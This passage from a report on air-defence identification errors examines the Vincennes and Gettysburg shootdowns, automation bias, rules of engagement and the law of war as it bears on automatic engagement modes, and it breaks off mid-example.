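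The exact order may not be reliable. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* describes a related study from 2000 with 22 factors, in which course, speed, flight profile and distance were among the most important. Both lists include origin, IFF, altitude, intelligence and emissions.

Participants seemed to begin with a guess about the kind of aircraft, which Liebhaber and Feher call a template. A template for an airliner might include a civil airport, a civil IFF code, a height above 20,000 feet and a low starting threat rating. The participant then compared the aircraft with the template, starting with the most important cues, and raised or lowered the rating. In the researchers' model, ratings run from 1 to 7. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. The model checks more than six cues only if one of the first six doesn't match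 the template.

The researchers found no sign that participants changed templates when cues contradicted them. In about 36% of the cases where something didn't fit, participants offered a reason that let them keep the template. Someone who had decided that a track was an airliner might put its low altitude down to engine trouble. A single contradiction among the six main cues often changed the threat rating, and it had more influence than the overall pattern of evidence or the number of cues a participant examined. In the Bayesian calculation, enough contrary evidence makes a different class the most likely one, but a person who keeps the first template may raise or lower the threat rating without reconsidering what the object is.

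Liebhaber and Feher turned the model into an algorithm and compared its threat ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was 0.71, so the algorithm accounted for about half the variation in the ratings. The reported p-value of 0.022 corresponds to a comparison of only ten data points, so the true correlation could be much higher or lower. The study also tested the algorithm against the participants' judgements rather than the aircraft's true identities, so an algorithm that repeated their mistakes would still score well.

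*Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of a Model Simulating the Human Air-Threat Assessment Process* (Ozkan, 2004) describes a program that might help with the problem of fixed templates. It weighs competing identities for each track, using the track data, intelligence and the political situation, and shows the user the reasons for its assessment. Ozkan, who had been an air-defence officer on a Turkish frigate, concluded from his tests that the program could make crews faster and more accurate. But he had programmed both the behaviour of the simulated civil, friendly and enemy aircraft and the software that identified them, so real aircraft would probably be harder for it to identify.

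### Iran Air flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late and four minutes after the ships opened fire. Vincennes's radar detected it 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away, heading towards the ship. As the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator, following a standing instruction, labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Seven minutes after take-off, Vincennes fired two missiles at it.

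The ship's computers had recorded the radar and IFF data and most of the operators' button presses. Fogarty's team compared these recordings with what the crew said they had seen and reported.

| | What the system recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode 3, code 6760, throughout | Mode 2, code 1100, which they associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Height | A steady climb, reaching 12,950 feet at launch | A descent, with several people remembering about 7,800 feet |
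| Speed | A gradual increase to about 385 knots | An increase, with one operator remembering 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a corridor 20 nautical miles wide, about 3 miles from its centre | Off the centreline that airliners usually followed, and turning towards the American ships |

The IFF error probably came from the way one console worked. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left the airport, and his separate IFF readout was set to question aircraft at that distance. The setting did not follow the track, so for almost 90 seconds, while the airliner flew towards the ship, he was still questioning whatever was at Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far along the sea surface, so Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode 2 reply. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal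 voice circuit, and another operator labelled the track "F-14" on the large display.

The crew could have caught this mistake. The tactical information coordinator, who helped maintain the air picture, questioned the aircraft again and received only the Mode 3 code. The identification supervisor had looked at the airline schedule when the track appeared, but the flight was late. One officer noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told the captain that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged him with a raised hand. By then most of the team believed they were tracking an F-14, and the aircraft's origin, the reported IFF code and the recent intelligence all fitted that belief. Liebhaber and Feher's participants later gave these three cues the most weight.

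The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The large displays could not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a list of figures on a console. The altitudes they called out were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that it was descending, although the altitude on his own console must have been rising. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused the figures for altitude and distance, or called out only the falling distance, which others took for altitude. Some of the crew also seem to have misremembered the altitudes afterwards. One supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet matched the aircraft's height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, when the wreckage was falling towards the sea.

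Fogarty also consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he expects. This would explain why the coordinator looked at a rising number and reported a falling one. However, the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and had no way to test their diagnosis, and a simple misreading would also explain his report. Both explanations could be true, because a crew expecting an F-14 to attack would be less likely to notice that someone had misread a number.

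Vincennes sent repeated warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies, and the aircraft's silence seemed to confirm the threat. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilots were probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to listen to the civil distress frequency. The warnings gave the aircraft's course and speed but not its transponder code, so pilots who heard them might not have realised the warnings were meant for them. On the military frequency, the Vincennes crew were by then addressing an "Iranian F-14".

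The captain was busy with the gunboats and relied on his senior air-defence officer, who passed on the report of a rapid descent as fact. A console directly in front of the officer showed the altitude, but he didn't check it. He told the inquiry that he "had no reason to doubt" the men who made the reports.

Fogarty and his superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been an unidentified object from a military airfield, flying towards a ship in combat and ignoring warnings. He doubted that the altitude alone would have determined the decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought that the final report of a descent might have been decisive. Fogarty wrote that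 the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his computers.

Crist's view seems more convincing. The captain had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited because his crew had detected no radar emissions from the supposed fighter. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing might have made him hesitate again. Fogarty himself called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. But this shows only that the captain might have waited longer, and, as Crowe pointed out, other evidence still looked threatening.

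USS Sides, another American frigate about 18 nautical miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. At least two of her crew judged it to be a "Haj" flight, their name for this regular airline service, though the officer they said they had told did not remember hearing it. Her captain also decided it was no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not fighting gunboats. Even so, people with similar sensor data but different expectations judged the aircraft correctly.

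Before firing, the captain asked the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, to agree to the engagement, but Less could not independently check the crew's identification of the aircraft. His flagship had no usable live data link to Vincennes, so he knew only what the cruiser's crew told him by voice, including that the aircraft was an F-14. He agreed, but told the captain to warn the aircraft first. The crew's mistaken account then reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal corridor.

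### USS Gettysburg

The equipment on USS Vincennes worked well, but the crew misread or ignored what it recorded. On USS Gettysburg 36 years later, the equipment was faulty and the crew relied on it too much.

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group in the Red Sea. The group had just carried out its first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes from the Navy's investigation, describes how Gettysburg's crew then mistook an American F/A-18 for one of these missiles and fired at it. The jet was carrying fuel for other aircraft and was about to land on the carrier. Its two crew members saw Gettysburg's missile turn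 towards them and ejected before it hit.

The cruiser fired at a second F/A-18 about a minute later. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

Two of the main ways to recognise a friendly aircraft were unreliable. Link 16, the data link on which friendly aircraft report their positions, had dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours. The IFF system intermittently displayed old replies, failed to show replies in the encrypted Mode 5, or failed to match replies with tracks from the network that combines several ships' radar data. Crew members told investigators that such problems were frequent, but those on watch that night did not know the IFF system wasn't working. Nobody had properly reported the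 faults up the chain of command.

A crew that doesn't know about an IFF fault will treat silence as much stronger evidence than it is. The worked example assumed that only 5% of friends fail to answer IFF, which left the silent aircraft 72% likely to be hostile after its missile-like approach. With the same priors and the same approach, a crew that knew its equipment was missing half of all friendly replies would have judged the aircraft 72% likely to be a friend and only 26% likely to be hostile. These figures are invented and do not describe the Red Sea, where a raid was under way and the prior for hostile would have been higher.

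Other sources of information were also weaker than usual. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead was also having problems with its radar.

The crew also had little recent experience working with the carrier. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had returned to the Red Sea three days before the shooting. Her crew took no part in planning that night's attack on Yemen. They may therefore have known less than they should have about when and by what route the jets would return, information that might have made up for a missing IFF reply. During the engagement, people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

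The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives the causes as too few chances to train together, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.

The investigators concluded that the captain had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged his decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him. According to The Washington Times (2025), the returning jets appeared as unknown contacts despite "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly. The investigators also held that the captain could have understood and addressed the faults and the crew's lack of skill. This makes the criticism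 of him fairer than if the faults had been impossible to discover, although others had failed to report them and the IFF problem also affected other ships. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system.

### Automation bias and independent evidence

Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators faulted people at several levels on Gettysburg for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead an operator to act on a wrong label or to overlook a threat because the machine hasn't raised an alarm.

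Vincennes is a less clear case. The crew trusted each other's spoken reports over the computer's correct record of the flight. But once an operator had labelled the track "F-14", the label appeared on the large display like any other data. A colleague who read it there could easily have taken it as confirmation of what he had just heard, although both came from the same mistaken IFF reading.

Researchers could measure the strength of automation bias by giving similar crews the same simulated tracks with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. An accident inquiry can't measure it, because it covers one crew on one occasion and the investigators already know the crew was wrong. If crews in the experiment fired at 4% of friendly aircraft that had no label and 15% of those wrongly labelled hostile, the wrong label would account for the extra 11 percentage points. The simulation would also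 have to include attackers, because a crew that distrusted every label would avoid firing at friendly aircraft but let enemies through.

There is a good case for keeping people in the decision, because they can use information that nobody has entered in the computer, such as a phone call about a late flight, and can notice when the whole situation makes little sense. The officer on Vincennes who suggested the aircraft was a commercial flight was right, as were the sailors on Sides. The captain also gave his crew more time by hesitating at 20 nautical miles, but they didn't use it to correct the error.

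However, a person who sees only the machine's conclusion has little basis for disagreeing with it. Suppose that software wrongly labels ten of 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile. An operator who also has an accurate list of returning missions might recognise eight of them as friendly, while an operator who has only the label and the missing IFF reply that produced it might recognise one. A second officer with the same display would help little, just as a second unanswered interrogation adds little to the first. Admiral Less was in this position when he approved the engagement of Flight 655, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little beyond the computer's classification and an unanswered IFF interrogation.

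A person can catch the machine's mistakes only with access to evidence that could reveal them and enough time to examine it. People also make their own mistakes, as they did on the USS Vincennes, so requiring human approval doesn't by itself make an engagement safer. Safety depends more on what the person knows and whether colleagues feel able to object.

Better displays can help with part of this. Liebhaber and Feher proposed a window beside each track that lists the evidence for and against a threat, with the raw values and bars showing how much each contributes. The officers they consulted preferred the bars to panels with only text and figures. The officers also objected to showing the overall threat rating as a number, which they thought would look more precise than it was. Crowe recommended that Aegis's large displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. On Vincennes,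 either change would have put the correct altitude where more people could see it. On Gettysburg, a list of evidence would have included the missing IFF reply, and it would have misled the crew unless it also showed that the IFF system was faulty.

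## When rules of engagement and the law of war make an object a target

A crew that has correctly identified the silent aircraft still needs permission to fire at it. Rules of engagement (ROE) can permit this based on the aircraft's conduct, if it is attacking or about to attack, or its status, if it belongs to a force that the proper authority has declared hostile. The law of war also sets limits, which ROE cannot relax.

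Governments keep most rules of engagement for real operations secret, but two public documents set out the main ideas. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, reprints unclassified parts of the US standing rules, which date from 2005 and were still current when the handbook appeared. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) lists numbered sample rules that any country can adapt.

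### Conduct or status

The American rules define a hostile act as "an attack or other use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the proper authority designates. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of them. Both definitions also cover force meant to stop US forces from carrying out their mission.

Cole and colleagues define the terms in much the same way, but divide hostile intent into capability and intention. A crew must reasonably believe, based on everything it knows at the time, that an attack is imminent. An enemy fighter within range of the base can attack it, but may be on its way somewhere else.

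The word "imminent" in the American rules "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so a battery doesn't have to wait until bombs are falling. A bomber that can release a missile from 80 kilometres away may pose an imminent threat while it is still more than five minutes from the base.

American commanders have a right and an obligation to defend their units in this way. In some other countries it is only a right, and a higher headquarters may restrict it. Only the President or the Secretary of Defense can extend this protection to foreign forces, so an American battery beside an allied one needs to know in advance whether either has done so.

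Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may fire at its members without seeing a hostile act or hostile intent. The *Operational Law Handbook* describes this as a shift "from conduct to status". Rule 30A in the Sanremo menu permits attacks on declared hostile forces within a specified area, and the drafter fills in the names of the forces. If the drafter lists only an enemy state's armed forces, a battery may fire at that state's bombers and at an unarmed military transport flying home, but not at its airliners.

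Relying on status and relying on conduct are vulnerable to different mistakes. A crew that relies on status doesn't have to consider what the aircraft is doing, so misidentification alone can lead it to kill the wrong people. If the crew relies on conduct, it doesn't have to establish whose aircraft it is, but it has to infer the pilot's purpose from a track on a screen and can misread it. The captain of USS Vincennes relied on conduct, and the false report that the aircraft was descending mattered because it seemed to show the pilot's purpose.

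The two documents also start from opposite defaults. Under the American rules, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless the rules restrict it or require higher approval. Cole and colleagues assume that a commander has no authority beyond self-defence unless a rule grants it. In a coalition, two battery commanders could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same gap in the ROE.

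### Positive identification

ROE often require "positive identification" before a crew fires, but the phrase has two meanings. The cards that American ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 defined it as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". In air defence, the Joint Chiefs use it to mean identifying an object by its own characteristics, such as its appearance, radar emissions or IFF reply, rather than by whether it follows the airspace rules. A crew that recognises an airliner has positively identified it in the air-defence sense, but has also established that it is not a legitimate target.

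The Sanremo menu lets a commander specify what counts as identification. Rule 31A allows only visual identification, including through binoculars and telescopes, so a battery could not fire at the silent aircraft from 100 kilometres unless a fighter went to look at it. Rule 31C lets the commander choose how many of 13 means of identification the crew must use, and in what combination. These include IFF, thermal imaging, intercepted signals, data links, and the track's origin and behaviour. Another rule can prohibit using information from a particular source, which would help if an ally's data link had been producing false tracks.

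Requiring two means of identification adds little if one fault can make both fail. IFF and a radio call both need a response from the aircraft, so a rule that accepted those two would barely protect a friendly aircraft with an electrical failure.

### Weapons control orders and the word "hostile"

Air-defence commanders also issue weapons control orders, which determine how freely units may fire and can differ by area. The table shows how the three standard orders apply to the silent aircraft under two different labels.

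| Order | What the crew may fire at | If the label is unknown | If the label is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything it has not positively identified as friendly | May fire | May fire |
| Weapons tight | Only tracks identified as hostile | Hold fire | May fire |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | Hold fire | Hold fire |

The crew can fire in self-defence under all three orders. Otherwise, weapons free allows them to fire at an object that has not been labelled hostile, while under weapons hold, a hostile label does not authorise them to fire.

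A weapons-free order can be very dangerous in mixed traffic. In the worked example, six in seven of the aircraft that fail to answer IFF are friendly or civil, and the crew could fire at all of them. The order therefore makes sense only where commanders have good reason to believe there are no friendly or civil aircraft.

The authority to label a track hostile is separate from the authority to engage it, and declaring a whole force hostile is reserved for a more senior authority. Commanders can restrict firing further by "retaining" a rule, which in the Sanremo scheme means that the rule cannot be used until a named commander activates it. A battery may therefore have a rule that covers a silent aircraft exactly and still need that commander to activate it before firing.

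### Three rules for one aircraft

Suppose that the base's commander is choosing between three rules based on the Sanremo menu.

- The self-defence rule permits fire in response to a hostile act or hostile intent.
- The hostile-force rule permits fire at the enemy's armed forces, once the crew has identified the target by at least two of three means: sight, intercepted radar signals, and the track's origin and behaviour.
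- The zone rule permits fire at any aircraft that comes within 50 kilometres of the base and fails to leave when warned.

The silent aircraft flies at 250 metres a second and enters the zone 200 seconds after detection. The crew warns it by radio for a minute, during which it flies another 15 kilometres, leaving it 35 kilometres and 140 seconds from the base. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which it turns round at this point. Another unit then reports that it took off from an enemy military airfield, and a receiver picks up a radar that only the enemy's fighters carry.

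| Rule | 100 km away, no IFF reply | 35 km away, still approaching after a minute of warnings | Turning away, now identified as an enemy fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | No | Only if the crew reasonably believes an attack is imminent | Probably not, because the threat seems to have ended |
| Hostile force | No | No, because its behaviour is only one of the three means | Yes |
| Zone | No | Yes | No, because it is leaving |

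The hostile-force rule protects a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, but it would also protect an enemy bomber that the crew could not identify, so commanders leave the right of self-defence in place alongside it. The zone rule is the easiest to apply under pressure and would be the easiest to program, but it doesn't depend on who is aboard. Only the self-defence rule requires the crew to judge the pilot's intent, so two competent crews could reach different answers from the same display.

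### What the law of war adds

Cole and colleagues state that rules of engagement (ROE) may be stricter than the law of war but may never permit an attack that the law forbids. The *Operational Law Handbook* advises drafters not to restate the law in their ROE. So a zone rule that doesn't mention airliners still doesn't permit a crew to shoot one down.

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States and Iran have signed it but not ratified it. However, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) write in *Out of the Loop* that most of its rules on the conduct of attacks reflect customary international law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty. Article 49 of the protocol defines "attack" to include violence in defence, so a battery that shoots at a bomber is carrying out an attack in the legal sense.

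| Articles | Duty | What it means for the silent aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 48 and 52(2) | Attack only military objectives | A bomber qualifies by its nature, an airliner only if its use makes it one |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify the target | Repeat the IFF interrogation, call headquarters and air traffic control, try the radio |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians | Fire where wreckage will fall on empty ground, if there is a choice |
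| 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | Count civilians on board and those underneath |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military | Stop if a friendly reply or a matching flight plan arrives |
| 58 | Protect civilians under one's own control from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible | Keep batteries and airliners apart, or close the airspace |

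Article 49(3) of the treaty applies these rules to warfare that may affect civilians on land and otherwise leaves the law of air and sea warfare unchanged, so lawyers can argue about whether a given article directly protects passengers in an airliner over the ocean. The argument has limited practical effect because customary law also forbids attacks on civilians there, and Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea and in the air.

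How much verification is "feasible" depends on the time available. If the crew has six minutes left, it can call headquarters, and it has not done everything feasible if it doesn't. With twenty seconds left, it may only have time for another IFF interrogation. The duty to verify also applies to people who plan the battle, since a commander who never obtains the civil flight schedule makes verification harder for every crew.

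Article 58 is relevant to Flight 752 because Iran left the airspace above its missile unit open on a night when it expected an attack. Closing the airspace for a few hours would have protected the passengers whatever the operator believed he saw. Iran is not a party to the treaty, so the article does not bind it as treaty law, but the disruption from a closure would have been small compared with the risk.

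### Debris, passengers and civil aircraft

An interception over land drops wreckage, fuel and perhaps an unexploded warhead on whoever is below. Suppose the silent aircraft is flying level at 5,000 metres and 250 metres a second when a missile breaks it up. Ignoring air resistance, the pieces would take about 32 seconds to fall (√(2 × 5,000 / 9.8)) and travel 8 kilometres forward. Most would land short of that because the air slows them. If a town is next to the base, an interception 8 kilometres out might drop wreckage on it, but one 35 kilometres out would not.

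The duty to verify a target can therefore conflict with the duty to minimise harm. Each additional check reduces the risk of shooting the wrong aircraft, but it also takes time, so the wreckage falls closer to the town. Proportionality permits some shots that endanger people on the ground, because stopping a bomber is a substantial military advantage. But it requires someone to have considered where the wreckage would fall, and planners can do much of that before any aircraft appears.

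Proportionality means different things in self-defence and in the law of targeting. Under the American standing rules, force in self-defence is proportionate if it is no more than a decisive response to the threat requires, whereas proportionality in targeting concerns harm to civilians. A single missile fired at a hijacked airliner might be a proportionate response to the threat while killing 200 passengers. A crew that considered only self-defence would not weigh those deaths, the hardest part of the decision.

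Corn, in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, argues that the American rules encourage this kind of confusion. They base individual and unit self-defence on the law governing when states may go to war, which in his view does not legally apply below the national level. Years of fighting insurgents then blurred the distinction between self-defence and the authority to attack enemy forces in wartime. His argument concerns the standing rules, but a Patriot crew faces the same problem. In a war, it may be allowed both to attack an enemy air force on sight and to defend itself against anyone. If it can't tell which permission it is using, it may not know which facts it has to establish.

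Civil aircraft have further protection in peacetime. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, states added Article 3 *bis* to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. The article requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but preserves their rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defence. The Convention also leaves states freedom of action in war, when most of the protection comes from the law of war.

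An airliner can lose that protection because of how it is used, for instance to carry troops into battle. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1995), an unofficial restatement of the law by lawyers and naval experts, includes refusing an order to stop among the activities that can make an enemy merchant ship a military objective. Its equivalent list for enemy civil aircraft includes refusing an order to identify themselves or change course. Under the manual, civil airliners may be attacked only as a last resort, and only if several further conditions are met.

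National law may be stricter. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner about to be used as a weapon. The court held that the state could not sacrifice innocent passengers, even to save people on the ground. A crew might therefore know exactly what such an aircraft was and what it was going to attack, and still have no authority to fire.

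### How much doubt is too much

Article 50(1) of the Protocol provides that, in case of doubt, people count as civilians. Article 52(3) has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. An airliner would seem to qualify, but this presumption is harder to apply to an unidentified track because the crew doesn't know what the object normally does. The presumption about people is therefore more useful for protecting the silent aircraft, if anyone is aboard. Neither presumption does much to protect an incoming object that the crew has good reason to believe is a missile.

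Britain and France qualified the presumption about people when they joined the treaty. Britain declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the reasonably available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops. France made a similar declaration about the safety of its forces.

The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". In July 2023 the Pentagon replaced that passage with a requirement that commanders presume people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

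The change made less difference in practice than its wording suggests. According to Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, an Army handbook had already described the presumption as the Army's practice, for operational and policy reasons. But the Army's legal school taught that the United States did not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law. The 2023 text therefore brought the Pentagon's stated legal view closer to what soldiers were already supposed to do. The Pentagon can rewrite the manual without the agreement of Congress or any ally, so the change is easier to reverse than a treaty.

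These versions could lead to different answers for the silent aircraft when it was 72% likely to be hostile. Under the plain wording of Article 50(1), a 28% chance that the people on board are friends or civilians seems to count as doubt, although the article was written to protect civilians, not a force's own pilots. A British commander would ask whether the doubt was substantial, while an American commander would ask whether the information indicated a military objective and might decide that a missile-like approach was enough to indicate one.

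None of these tests specifies how certain an attacker must be as a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a particular threshold. Judges have instead asked what was reasonable. In the 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, for example, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether someone with the attacker's information could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant.

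A reasonableness test suits air defence better than a fixed percentage because it can account for the time left and the checks still available. Firing at 72% is hard to defend under any of these versions while the crew could still call headquarters, but it may be reasonable once the crew has made every check it can and impact is seconds away, so the duty to verify will often matter more than the wording of the presumption.

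### Does silence show hostile intent?

If the silent aircraft ignores radio warnings and keeps coming, its failure to respond may count as evidence of hostile intent, according to Cole and colleagues. Their other example indicators include adopting an attack profile and closing within weapon range, but they stress that there is "no checklist" that settles whether intent is hostile.

There is a good argument for giving some weight to a failure to respond to a warning. An innocent pilot can easily show he is innocent by answering or turning away. An attacker can also avoid being shot by turning away, which ends the attack at least for the moment, so one who continues has passed up that chance. If crews could never draw any conclusion from a failure to respond, they would often have to wait for the first bomb or missile.

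But the argument depends on the pilot hearing the warning and knowing it is meant for him. Suppose 90% of innocent pilots who hear and understand a warning turn away, compared with 5% of attackers. If every innocent pilot hears and understands it, only 10% of them keep coming, so an attacker is 9.5 times as likely as an innocent aircraft to continue. If only half of them do, 55% keep coming, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. Before its missile-like approach, the silent aircraft was 14% likely to be hostile. An ignored warning at that point would have raised the probability to 60% in the first case but only to 22% in the second.

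Flight 655 is the clearest example of the second case. The warnings left out the aircraft's transponder code, so its pilots may not have realised that the warnings were meant for them. The sample warning by Cole and colleagues includes the aircraft's position, transponder code, height, course and speed, and the direction in which the pilot should turn. A pilot who hears his code has much less reason to think that the message is for someone else.

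Other tests of intent have similar limits. A ship can change course to see whether an aircraft turns to keep heading for it, but an air base can't. A crew can warn an aircraft by pointing a fire-control radar at it. A fighter's sensors may detect the radar, but an airliner has no equipment to do so. A cruise missile won't respond to any warning either, but its lack of response adds no information beyond its flight path.

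An aircraft may also have the right not to turn away, for example if it is following an international air corridor or is an enemy state's patrol aircraft in international airspace in peacetime. Cole and colleagues provide a model announcement for a warning area in international waters, in which the force asks aircraft to keep in radio contact but states that it does not intend to impede their freedom of overflight. A pilot who declines that request has broken no rule. The *San Remo Manual* refers to "refusing" an order, which means more than failing to answer it.

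How broadly crews interpret hostile intent affects who gets killed. Gaston (2017), in a study published by the Global Public Policy Institute, quotes an investigator who called the way US troops used self-defence and hostile intent in Afghanistan "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012, and says other military studies reached similar conclusions. But she also found that very narrow rules, common in European countries, could limit soldiers' ability to respond to ambiguous threats and to protect civilians. Her evidence comes from ground operations, where soldiers can often see the person they suspect. An air-defence crew usually can't, so its risk of misreading intent is probably greater.

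One technique used by ground troops transfers fairly well to air defence. The *Operational Law Handbook* describes checkpoints with signs, barriers and warning lights arranged so that a driver's response reveals something about his intentions. It adds that this is much harder for a patrol or convoy, which can't arrange the road in advance. A fixed air base with a published zone, a well-known radio frequency and a marked corridor around it resembles a checkpoint, while a warship in a busy strait is more like a convoy.

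Failure to respond is therefore evidence of hostile intent only to the extent that the pilot probably received the warning and was free to comply. On its own, it should rarely justify firing at an aircraft that may have people aboard. It is stronger evidence when the aircraft has ignored several specific warnings, left every normal route and begun an approach that makes little sense except as an attack.

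### Deciding in advance for a whole class

An automatic mode lets a commander judge a whole class of objects beforehand, instead of having someone judge each aircraft as it arrives. For example, the commander might decide that the system may fire at anything with the speed and trajectory of a ballistic missile. Lawyers disagree about whether the law of war permits this and, if so, how far in advance the decision can be made.

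In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) find that the law gives no general answer on how much human involvement it requires. They trace much of the disagreement to two views of what the law regulates. One view is that it regulates only effects, so a force may use any combination of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. The other is that it also requires people to make certain evaluations, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive.

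Schmitt and Thurnher take a position close to the effects view. They argue that some conceivable autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, while the lawfulness of others depends on how a force uses them. They say people remain involved because a designer or operator has to program the system's limits and an operator has to decide to use it in a particular place. They also warn that a ban could rule out weapons that might harm fewer civilians than existing ones.

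Schmitt and Thurnher were replying to Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that had called in 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons because it believed they could not meet the legal standards. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that the group had not proposed banning systems with less autonomy, among which they count Patriot and Aegis. Both sides therefore allowed for some supervised air defence, and they disagree mostly about its limits.

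The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed limits of this kind in 2021. The table compares them with what the effects view would imply.

| | If only effects matter | The Red Cross's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Anywhere the user can foresee lawful results | A limited area, for example one where no civilians are present |
| Duration | As long as the user's assumptions about the area remain true | A limited period, with a person able to intervene and switch the system off |
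| Target type | Any lawful target that the system can recognise reliably enough | For example, only objects that are military by nature |

Where a system is used in automatic mode, and for how long, matters even if it is judged only by its effects. Suppose that 100 friendly or civil flights cross the defended area each day, and that one in 10,000 would wrongly meet the conditions for automatic fire. The chance of a wrongful engagement is about one in 14,000 if the system is in automatic mode for a ten-minute missile raid, and about one in 14 if it stays in that mode for a week. Enlarging the area also raises the risk, because more flights cross it. A commander who accepts the risk for a ten-minute raid therefore hasn't accepted the risk for a week, even though the software and the class of target are the same.

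The commander's assumptions also become less reliable over time. Boulanin and colleagues note that an autonomous weapon lets people decide to use force further in advance, based on assumptions about conditions at the moment of attack. An order given while the airspace was closed may still be in effect when the airspace reopens and an airliner takes off. Anyone who accepts judgements made in advance therefore needs a way to notice when the facts behind them have changed.

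The choice of target class matters even more. Ballistic missiles carry nobody and there is no innocent reason for one to fall on a base, so correctly recognising one settles most of the legal questions in advance. But a commander can't settle beforehand whether the next aircraft that fails to answer IFF will be a lawful target. Even with a suitable class, the system can misidentify a target if the computer's criteria for that class are too broad, as they were when Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile.

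For missile defence during a short raid, the two views lead to much the same practice, since a commander who cares only about effects would also limit the area, the time and the target type. The views differ in practice if tests show that a machine wrongly shoots fewer crewed aircraft than a trained crew does. Under the effects view, a commander could then lawfully let the machine decide whether to engage the silent aircraft. The other view would still require a person to judge whether that particular aircraft was a lawful target, even if the person was more likely to be wrong.

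## How engagement rules are set in deployed air-defence systems

A commander who lets a system fire at a whole class of objects has to describe that class in terms a computer can test. The computer holds each track's identity, type, speed, height, heading and position. The commander writes a doctrine statement, which sets conditions on these and specifies a response, such as an alert, a recommendation to fire or a launch. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) describes the doctrine in US warships as "a collection of rules" for responding to sensor data. The system checks every track against the active rules and, when a track meets a rule's conditions, applies that rule's response.

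### One rule and three tracks

Suppose the commander of the air base enters this invented statement.

If a track

- is labelled unknown, suspect or hostile,
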